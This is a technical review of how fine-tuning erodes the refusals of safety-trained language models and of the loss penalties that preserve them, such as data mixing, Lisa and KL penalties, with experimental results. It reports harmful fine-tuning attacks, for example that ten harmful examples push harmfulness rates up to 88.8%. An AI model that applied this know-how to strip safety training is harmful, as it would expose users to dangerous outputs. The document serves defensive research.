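# Safety penalties in fine-tuning and the harmful-prompt datasets they rely on

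## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and how a penalty is added

Fine-tuning trains a working language model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one job, such as sorting film reviews or answering a bank's customers in the bank's tone. Most chat models have also had safety training, which taught them to decline certain requests. These requests are called harmful prompts, and any response that declines one is a refusal, whatever its wording. Fine-tuning on a new job tends to make the model refuse harmful prompts less often, and this is often unintended. One remedy is to add a safety penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows as the model departs from its earlier safe behaviour. Many versions of the penalty need a dataset of harmful prompts.

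### The loss that fine-tuning minimises

In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt $x$ with the response $y$ that the model should give. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Training changes the weights $\theta$ so that the target responses become more probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

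$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the inner sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula includes only the prompts in the training data, so if those are all film reviews, $L_{\text{task}}$ has the same value whether the model refuses harmful prompts or answers them. Yet every update changes weights that refusals also depend on.

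Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 8 for the rank (the width of $B$) and perhaps 4,096 on a side for the full matrix. At those sizes, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Freezing $W_0$ does not by itself protect refusals, because the correction acts on every prompt, harmful or not. Switching the correction off restores the original safety-trained model, which many safety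 penalties need as a reference model for comparison.

A model's refusals come from an earlier round of similar training. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe how developers train a pretrained model on demonstrations of refusing harmful prompts, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. This training does not remove what the model learned in pretraining. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) think of safety training as routing: the pretrained model already has internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects them to a refusal instead of an answer. On this view, later fine-tuning only has to disturb that connection to weaken refusals.

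### Who runs the training

Many customers fine-tune models through a service. They upload examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and they use the result through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts and receive responses. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, noted in a policy brief that customers can change a closed model this way without access to its parameters. Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering or planning such fine-tuning.

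The customer controls the data and very little else. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service, where the only setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that the provider fully controls the algorithm and its settings and keeps a stock of harmful prompts with safe answers. Such a provider can add a safety penalty to every fine-tuning job, and the customer cannot remove it.

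With open weights, by contrast, whoever downloads the model runs the training and decides whether to include the penalty. Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source developers could at least release training software that mixes in safety data by default. This would help careless users keep the refusals but would not stop anyone determined to remove them. A developer can therefore impose a safety penalty on other people only when they fine-tune the model through a service it controls.

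Providers might prefer a fix that adds no cost per customer. Repeating the whole safety training after each job would be expensive, as the survey notes, and could undo some of the customer's fine-tuning. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) describes even the extra computation of continual-learning methods during fine-tuning as impractical for a service, and instead hardens the model once, beforehand. *Booster* does the same. But the timings in *Booster* seem to weaken this objection. Lisa, a defence that works during fine-tuning, took 0.10 hours per job, the same as plain fine-tuning, and used 45 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. Other methods may well need more time or memory.

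### What researchers measure

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. For a test set $\mathcal{H}$, Guo and colleagues compute

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge finds the response to } x \text{ unsafe}\right],$$

with another language model as the judge. The name comes from security research and can mislead, since the test prompts may be quite ordinary requests without any trick in them.

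"Harmful score" is a looser term for a rating of how harmful the responses are, and its meaning varies between papers. In *Booster* it is the percentage of responses to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts that a moderation classifier flags. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5, and reported both the average and a "harmfulness rate", the share of responses that received a 5. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses "harmful score" and "attack success rate" for the same quantity, measured with the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B. Scores from these papers are therefore not directly comparable. The classifiers also make mistakes. When Huang and colleagues tested the moderation model that much of this work relies on, it classified 7.71% of harmful data as harmless and 3.64% of harmless data as harmful. Differences of a point or two between methods probably deserve little weight.

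Task accuracy is the share of test items the fine-tuned model gets right on the task it was fine-tuned for. In school mathematics, an answer is right if the final number is correct. Open-ended tasks have no single right answer, so researchers usually use a stronger model to grade the responses.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so over-refusal needs a separate measure. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. The survey's two main metrics, harmful score and task accuracy, don't test for it directly, though it can still lower task accuracy. In the *Booster* experiments, a safety-trained model reached only 81.5% on a sentiment task after fine-tuning on clean data, compared with about 92% or 93% when some of the data were harmful. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the model had over-fitted its safety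 training and was refusing harmless questions.

### Erosion with harmful data and with benign data

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known through experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned both models and tested them on 330 harmful prompts from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. The models' safety training had used thousands or millions of examples, but fine-tuning on ten examples that answered harmful prompts raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for the Llama model. With 100 examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%.

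Benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful examples, did less damage, but still did some in every case tested. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and for the Llama model from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar set, raised them from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. This finding is much of the reason for using safety penalties, because a provider can screen uploads for harmful examples, as OpenAI and Google came to do, but a benign dataset contains none to detect.

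Both models are now outdated, but the effect persists in newer ones. Guo and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples, in models whose rates started near zero. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after plain LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though harmful data caused a larger loss. How much a benign dataset weakens safety also depends on which examples it contains, which *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) treats as established by earlier work.

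Some experiments found no such damage. In *Vaccine*, fine-tuning on benign data did not break the safety training on any of the three datasets, and in *Booster* the harmful score after clean fine-tuning was 1.3. The settings probably explain much of this. The same group's survey used a low learning rate partly because the harmful score did not rise much at that rate. Its main task also has one-word answers, positive or negative, whereas Alpaca trains the model to do whatever the user asks. Together, the results suggest that benign fine-tuning can badly erode refusals but does not always do so.

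### Two losses that move separately

"Weakened refusals" can mean that a model has become less likely to give a particular written refusal to a harmful prompt, or more likely to give a particular harmful answer. The first change raises the refusal loss, which is the cross-entropy of the refusal (the survey calls this the alignment loss). The second lowers the harmful loss, which is the cross-entropy of the harmful answer. Either change erodes safety, and one can happen without the other because the model can give many other responses.

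The survey brings together measurements of both from *Vaccine* and *Booster*. The group took Llama-2-7B in its version without safety training and taught it to refuse themselves, since they could follow the refusal loss only if they had the data behind it. In the survey's own account of the setup this took 1,000 examples and 50 passes, by which time the refusal loss was close to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, and replaced a varying share of the data with harmful examples. These are the results from *Booster*, where the safety training used 5,000 examples:

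| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful score (% of responses flagged) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 92.9 |

Anyone who watched only the right-hand column would notice nothing wrong.

The refusal loss rose with the share of harmful data because the model was forgetting the refusals it had learned. In a model that had never had safety training, this loss started high and stayed there. Training steps on harmful data sharply lowered the harmful loss, even on examples outside the training data, so the model had learned to answer harmful prompts in general and had not just memorised the training texts. Steps on pure SST-2 raised the harmful loss slightly, so in this setup benign data did not teach the model to answer harmful prompts.

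The refusal loss can mislead because it tracks particular wordings. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of the stored refusal from 0.8 to 0.2 and a politer refusal takes up the difference, the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.61 even though the model is as safe as before. The safety training in these experiments was also small by commercial standards, and all of the curves come from a single seven-billion-parameter model. The directions of the changes are believable, but their sizes may not carry over to a vendor's chat model.

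Guo and colleagues studied models after benign fine-tuning, and their results fit the idea that refusal and compliance are two separate quantities. They measured how strongly each layer favours the typical opening words of a refusal and those of a compliant answer at the start of the response. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal still built up through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights, and a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. A penalty therefore only has to keep the model's existing tendency to refuse stronger than its tendency to comply, rather than teach it to refuse again.

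The reason refusals weaken so easily is less settled. A common explanation is gradient conflict, in which a few unusual benign examples push the weights in directions that oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random subset. All three subsets broke safety to a similar degree, so gradient conflict may be enough to cause the collapse but is not necessary for it. They propose that refusal behaviour becomes fragile near the output. In one part of the final layer, the sensitivity of refusals to small weight changes grew 11.2-fold after benign fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. LoRA reduced the early collapse in their experiments, but its benefit shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

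### The penalised objective

Since $L_{\text{task}}$ is blind to harmful prompts, the direct repair is to add something that is not:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the safety penalty $L_{\text{safe}}$ relative to the task loss $L_{\text{task}}$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step follows the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \nabla L_{\text{safe}}$, so the penalty doesn't hinder the task when the two gradients agree, but when they conflict, a larger $\lambda$ favours safety over the task. Most methods keep $\lambda$ constant. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) varies it between a floor and a ceiling, raising it whenever a separate model, called a safety critic, predicts more harmful behaviour.

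Methods of this form differ in two choices, one of which is what to compare. The simplest option is target text. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is then the cross-entropy of written refusals, which is the refusal loss itself, and adding it amounts to mixing refusals into the training data. Another option is to compare the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and the reference model, usually with a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *RefusalGuard* compares internal states, the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes a prompt. *Vaccine* had earlier measured how far such states drift during fine-tuning and found that the drift grew along with the harmful score, which is suggestive but only a correlation.

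The candidate penalties differ from the first step of fine-tuning. The model starts out identical to the reference model, so any distance between them is zero, and a smooth distance such as the KL divergence also has zero gradient at that point. It begins to affect training only once the model has changed. A penalty based on written refusals can affect training from the first step, and it may push the model towards wordings it never used before.

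The survey classifies methods that keep the model close to the original as distance regularisation and methods that add refusals to the training data as data mixing, but the same equation describes both. According to the survey, distance regularisation should help against both harmful and benign data, since training on either moves the model away from the original. This prediction is based on how the method works, and the survey does not rank defences by experiment because the papers test them against different data.

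The other choice is which inputs to use for the comparison. The task data are already available, so nobody has to collect harmful prompts. Comparing target text on these data would only repeat the task loss, so the penalty has to compare output probabilities or internal states instead. But the task data are exactly where the customer wants the model to change, and the model's behaviour on them is weak evidence of how it would respond to a harmful prompt. The alternative is a separate safety set of harmful prompts, paired with refusals or stored outputs of the reference model. A penalty on this set acts on the model's responses to harmful prompts without constraining it on the task examples, but someone has to supply the prompts, and the penalty covers only the kinds of harm they include.

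## Training on refusals alongside the task

The simplest safety penalty treats refusals as extra training data. The written refusals in its safety set may come from a person, another model or the reference model itself. At each training step, the program computes the task loss on a few task examples. It then draws a few harmful prompts, computes the cross-entropy of their refusals, multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the task loss before updating the weights. With $M$ harmful prompts $h_j$ and refusals $r_j$, the penalty is

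$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(r_{j,t}\mid h_j, r_{j,<t}).$$

This has the same form as the task loss, so ordinary fine-tuning software can compute it without keeping the reference model in memory.

### Mixing refusals into the data sets the penalty weight

In practice, many developers never write down a $\lambda$. They shuffle the refusals into the task data and train on everything together. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes this as a single cross-entropy loss over the combined dataset. With $N$ task examples and $M$ refusals, that loss is

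$$\frac{N L_{\text{task}} + M L_{\text{safe}}}{N+M} = \frac{N}{N+M}\left(L_{\text{task}} + \frac{M}{N}\,L_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the penalised objective with $\lambda = M/N$. The factor in front only rescales the gradient, much as a slightly lower learning rate would, and common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it. If refusals make up a share $r$ of the data, then $\lambda = r/(1-r)$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.03 for a 3% share, 0.11 for 10% and 1 for 50%. *GR-SAP* (2026), which mixes in synthetic safety examples, uses a 10% share by default because that was enough to preserve safety in its experiments.

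The equivalence holds on average over many steps, but individual batches can differ a lot. If 3% of the data are refusals and the program draws five examples at a time, about 86% of batches contain no refusals. With 128 at a time, about 2% contain none. A program that draws task examples and refusals separately can include both in every batch. If it also averages the two losses separately, the weight no longer depends on $M/N$ and is the $\lambda$ the developer chose.

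The length of the responses also affects the strength of the penalty, because the formulas above add up the losses of all the tokens in a response. Suppose a developer adds 50 refusals of 40 tokens each to 1,000 film reviews with one-token labels. By number of examples, $\lambda$ is 0.05, but the refusals supply 2,000 of the 3,000 target tokens. If the task examples were instead 1,000 mathematics problems with 150-token solutions, the refusals would supply just over 1%. Averaging the loss over the tokens within each response would give every example equal weight. The percentage of safety examples in the data is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the penalty unless the response lengths and the averaging rule are also reported.

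Mixing also ties the refusals' weight to the number of harmful prompts. Doubling $\lambda$ makes the same refusals count twice as much, while doubling $M$ also adds new prompts. When the total number of examples is fixed, as in *GR-SAP*, each refusal replaces a task example, so some of the drop in task performance may come from having less task data.

### A few hundred refusals, and too many

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from a public set of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model, all from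 2023, with LoRA.

Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding just 100 safety examples lowered the harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 (a $\lambda$ of 0.025 to 0.05) lowered them substantially. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

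Over-refusal was the main drawback. Bianchi and colleagues tested for it with 50 prompts from the XSTest collection that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of them. The researchers suspected that it had learned to refuse prompts with alarming words because its training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

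The models in this experiment had no prior safety training, so the results show that a model can learn to refuse while it learns to follow instructions. The experiment didn't test whether a model keeps refusals it already has. Keeping them may well be easier, since Guo and colleagues needed only a few safety examples to restore refusals after benign fine-tuning.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) supports the suspicion about balance. It describes training a small Brazilian-Portuguese model for safety on a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general data. When its developers increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without changing the amount of general data, the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6% and over-refusal nearly doubled, though this comparison used only 34 harmless test prompts. A more careful experiment varied only the share of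 general data, from 10% to 60%. Safety was maintained at shares up to 30% and weakened from 40%, while over-refusal kept falling until 50% and then rose. No single share was best for both, but about 30% looks like a reasonable compromise for this model.

Harmless prompts that look harmful seem particularly useful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on refusals alone with training on an equal mix of refusals and harmless prompts written like attacks. In an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest harmful prompts, adding the harmless prompts raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 5.1%. Across the model's two training variants, it reduced refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%. That is a good trade-off, but the remaining refusal rate is still a serious problem.

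The quality of the safety set can matter more than its share. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three chat models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. When the safety examples came from BeaverTails, a large public dataset of harmful prompts and responses, a larger share made the models less safe. A small number of examples from another dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced the attack success rate. *DataRx* attributes the BeaverTails result to noisy or low-quality examples. If the targets include poor responses, a larger $\lambda$ trains the model more strongly to produce them.

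Mixing in safety examples can also fail when they cover the wrong problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models on research data in which every response was acceptable, and found that they then behaved badly in a privacy-sensitive setting. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the task examples four to one. The experiments also included a set of 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues. More refusals may be the wrong remedy, because this failure is not simply a loss of refusals.

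### Lisa: alternating between safety and task data

Training on refusals also adds computation for the provider, because every customer's job has to include some of it. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep that share of the training small. They began with a method that trains the model for $K_1$ steps on safety data, then for $K_2$ steps on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Over a whole job, this resembles mixing with a $\lambda$ of roughly $K_1/K_2$.

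Alternation worked well only when the safety data received most of the steps. Long stretches on the customer's data pulled the weights far from where the last safety stretch had ended, and the short safety stretches could not make up for it. The researchers call this excess drift and consider it the probable cause of the failure. Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", adds a proximal term, which penalises distance from an earlier set of weights. The two stretches then minimise

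$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{task}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the weights at the end of the latest stretch on task data and on safety data. The proximal term pulls the weights back with a force proportional to the distance and to $\rho$. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the alternation settles at a stationary point of the combined loss if $\rho$ is large enough.

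They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they had first taught to refuse using BeaverTails. The task was SST-2, the film-review set, and 10% of the customer's data were harmful. The harmful score, as in *Booster*, is the percentage of flagged responses:

| Steps on safety data / task data | Harmful score, alternation only | Harmful score, Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
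| 100 / 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 |

Plain fine-tuning gave 51.6. Lisa did better than equal alternation without the proximal term, even though it spent only a tenth of its steps on safety data. Averaged over harmful shares from 0% to 30%, Lisa's harmful score was 39.6, compared with 43.3 for ordinary mixing and 48.3 for plain fine-tuning. Its task accuracy was 94.8%, about half a point lower than either. However, Lisa drew on 10,000 safety examples and the mixing baseline on 1,000, which was meant to equalise computation, so part of Lisa's advantage may come from seeing more prompts.

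The extra training time was small. In the *Booster* timings, for example, a thousand steps took 125 seconds, compared with 116 for plain fine-tuning. The added computation depends on the number of trainable weights, which LoRA keeps low, and does not grow with dataset size.

The results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. About 34% of responses were already harmful before fine-tuning, so the initial safety training was weak. And when the customer's data were clean, the harmful score was 34.6 after plain fine-tuning and 34.9 with Lisa. There was hardly any damage to prevent in that case, so the experiment provides good evidence about harmful fine-tuning but almost none about benign fine-tuning.

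It is also unclear how much the refusals contributed. With the proximal term and no safety data, the average harmful score was 32.5, lower than Lisa's, but task accuracy dropped to 87.0%. Huang and colleagues explain that in this setup the term keeps the model near its starting weights. In Lisa, the anchor moves with every switch, which leaves more room to learn the task. Most of the protection seems to come from limiting how far the weights can move, which uses no harmful prompts.

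A later comparison did not find a consistent winner between Lisa and mixing. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The harmful scores are again percentages of flagged responses:

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Mixing in refusals | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
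| Film reviews (SST-2) | 41.7 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 26.8 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 23.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 |

Mixing also led to higher accuracy on all four tasks, by 3.6 points in mathematics and by far more on general instructions. It was clearly better on the two classification tasks. On general instructions, Lisa was much safer and mixing did worse than no defence, though the researchers give no spread for that task and the result may come from a single run. A provider that does not know what its customers will upload cannot choose a method from these figures alone.

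### Pushing the model away from unsafe answers

Bianchi and colleagues needed a stronger, safer model to write refusals. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, avoid this by penalising unsafe answers. They fine-tuned a base model on ordinary instructions, collected its answers to harmful prompts and kept 1,000 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. They then started again from the base model and trained it without any refusals, using the normal task loss on 20,000 Alpaca examples and a penalty on the flagged answers.

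If a penalty only lowered the probability of each unsafe answer, the model could switch to a synonym and give the same harmful advice. Lu and colleagues therefore use the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures the least movement needed to turn one probability distribution into another, with each bit of probability weighted by how far it moves. Two tokens are close together if the model represents them with similar vectors, called embeddings. Moving probability from an unsafe word to a near-synonym therefore adds little distance compared with moving it to an unrelated word.

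The general calculation is expensive, so the method maximises a simpler quantity derived from a lower bound. Let $\hat e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, scaled to length one, let $y_t$ be the unsafe token at position $t$, and let $Q_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to $v$ there. For one unsafe answer, the penalty is

$$-\sum_t \Big\lVert \hat e_{y_t} - \sum_{v} Q_t(v)\,\hat e_v \Big\rVert^2.$$

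The second term inside the norm is the average embedding of the model's prediction. Because of the minus sign, training moves that average away from the unsafe token. (The bound may be unnecessary. When one of the distributions is a single token, probability can move in only one way, and the exact distance is just the average price from that token to the others.)

Lu and colleagues compared this penalty with a simpler one on the likelihood of unsafe answers and with training on refusals as Bianchi and colleagues did. Adding up their counts over four test sets gives these numbers of harmful responses to 518 harmful prompts for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

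| Safety examples added to 20,000 | Training on refusals | Likelihood penalty | Earth Mover's Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |

With 100 examples, or 0.5% of the task data, the Earth Mover's Distance penalty did better than training on 1,000 refusals. It did not lower the quality of ordinary responses. GPT-4o mini rated them above a reference model's in 57.4% of cases, compared with 56.1% for plain fine-tuning.

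The penalty's weight in training is much larger than the 0.5% share of unsafe answers in the data. The method averages the two losses separately within each batch, so with $\lambda = 1$ a single unsafe answer counts as much as all the task examples in its batch combined. With batches of 128, just under half of the batches would contain an unsafe answer, so the penalty's average weight would be about 0.47. That is nearly a hundred times what it would be if all the examples were pooled into one average. The method does save data, but a comparison at equal weight would show more clearly how much of the saving comes from the distance measure.

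Removing refusals from the data did not prevent over-refusal. As training made the models safer, they refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, with roughly the same trade-off for all three methods. Lu and colleagues then added 3,335 harmless prompts containing alarming words, with helpful answers from another model. This made the model less safe, and when they raised $\lambda$ to compensate, it sometimes answered in languages other than English. They suspect the machine-written answers were the cause. Another possibility is that the penalty steers the model away from certain words but, unlike a written refusal, doesn't show it what to write instead. The equal mix of refusals and harmless prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* worked much better.

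Like Bianchi and colleagues, Lu and colleagues started from models without safety training, so their results also concern how models learn to be safe rather than whether they keep earlier refusals. The method requires storing harmful answers as well as harmful prompts.

### A teacher that supplies targets and filters data

Ham and colleagues keep the refusals but replace their fixed wording with the probabilities that a separate safe model, the refusal teacher, assigns to all possible tokens. They train the teacher first, then use these probabilities as the target for fine-tuning, so training also rewards other wordings that the teacher rates as likely. SafeHold combines written refusals with a KL term.

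The teacher trains on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. Periodically during training, the program averages the teacher's internal activations on each group of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a refusal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and an extra loss term pushes the two groups further apart along it.

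The teacher's weights then stay fixed while a base model, without safety training, learns the customer's task. Any customer prompt whose activations point too closely along the refusal direction drops out of the task loss. The full objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i) + \alpha T^2\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher},j}\,\Vert\,p^{T}_{\text{model},j}\big).$$

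Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, and $\omega_i$ is 0 for prompts the filter removes and 1 for the rest. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the tokens, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$. Because the base model initially differs from the teacher, the KL divergence affects training from the first step. In the experiments, the safety set was as large as the customer's dataset, a far larger share than in the other methods.

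On GSM8K, averaged over shares of harmful data from 0% to 50%, the method had a harmful score of 0.9 and a task accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 23.0 and 41.9% for ordinary mixing. When the researchers gave the older methods a filter of similar accuracy, mixing's harmful score fell to 1.1, with a task accuracy of 41.5%. Nearly all of the method's safety advantage therefore came from removing harmful data, though it was still 5.5 points more accurate on the task than mixing with a filter.

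Most of those five points seem to come from starting with the base model. Training it jointly on task and safety data, without the teacher, reached 46.5% accuracy, though with a harmful score of 3.1. A separate experiment with 10% harmful data removed parts of the method one at a time. The teacher's soft targets slightly worsened both accuracy and the harmful score without filtering, but raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0% with it. Ham and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer conflicts between the task and safety gradients, but in their own figures conflict predicted results poorly. With clean data, joint training from the base model had conflicts in about 35% of gradients, compared with about 4% when they fine-tuned an already safe model, yet it was safer and more accurate.

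A provider that owns the base model could use this method, but someone who has only a safety-trained chat model would have to start from a different point. The filter would also remove some of honest customers' data. It kept 97.7% of the harmless mathematics prompts but only 77.0% of those in AlpacaEval, so it would discard nearly a quarter of some legitimate datasets. When a dataset is entirely benign, the filter has nothing harmful to remove, and protection depends on the refusal targets alone.

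### What providers say they do

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers data mixing as a commercial service. The service, announced in *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), lets customers train Amazon's Nova models on a blend of their own data and data that Amazon has selected. According to the AWS documentation, customers can add samples from the datasets used to fine-tune Nova itself, and the listed categories include "responsible AI", mathematics and planning.

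This is close to the method of Bianchi and colleagues, but AWS describes it as an option for the customer, not a penalty that every job must include. The list gives only the category's name, so it is unclear whether its examples are refusals. AWS recommends blending mainly to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training, and to preserve skills such as reasoning. It offers separate tools for safety settings.

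It is not known whether OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic also mix in safety examples. Neither AWS's practice nor the screening of uploads at OpenAI and Google shows whether they do.

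## Penalising changes in the response probabilities

Ham and colleagues had to train their refusal teacher before they could use its probabilities as targets. A penalty can instead compare the fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of the original safety-trained model, which is already available.

### The KL penalty and its two directions

For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, the KL divergence is

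$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

A response has one such distribution at each position, given the prompt and the tokens so far. For harmful prompts $h_j$ with stored responses $r_j$, a typical penalty averages the divergence over positions and prompts:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|r_j|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_j,r_{j,<t})\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_j,r_{j,<t})\big).$$

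If the reference model gave all its probability to the stored token, the penalty would reduce to the cross-entropy of a written refusal. In practice, the reference model spreads its probability over several wordings, and the penalty preserves that spread.

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose a response to a harmful prompt can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. The reference model refuses with probability 0.95 and the tuned model with probability 0.30. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats:

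$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{ref}\,\Vert\,\text{tuned})=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.30}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.70}\approx 1.095-0.132=0.96,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\Vert\,\text{ref})=0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.95}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.05}\approx -0.346+1.847=1.50.$$

From reference to tuned (often called forward KL), the reference model's probabilities weight the terms. The penalty is large when the tuned model abandons something the reference model usually did, which here is refusing. From tuned to reference (reverse KL), the tuned model's own probabilities are the weights, and the penalty is large when the tuned model often does something the reference model almost never did, which here is answering. More extreme cases make the difference clearer:

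| Reference refuses | Tuned model refuses | KL, reference to tuned | KL, tuned to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.18 | 2.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 5.84 |

The reference-to-tuned value grows without limit as refusals disappear. If the reference model answers 5% of the time, the tuned-to-reference value cannot exceed $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. That value can become very large only if the reference model hardly ever answers.

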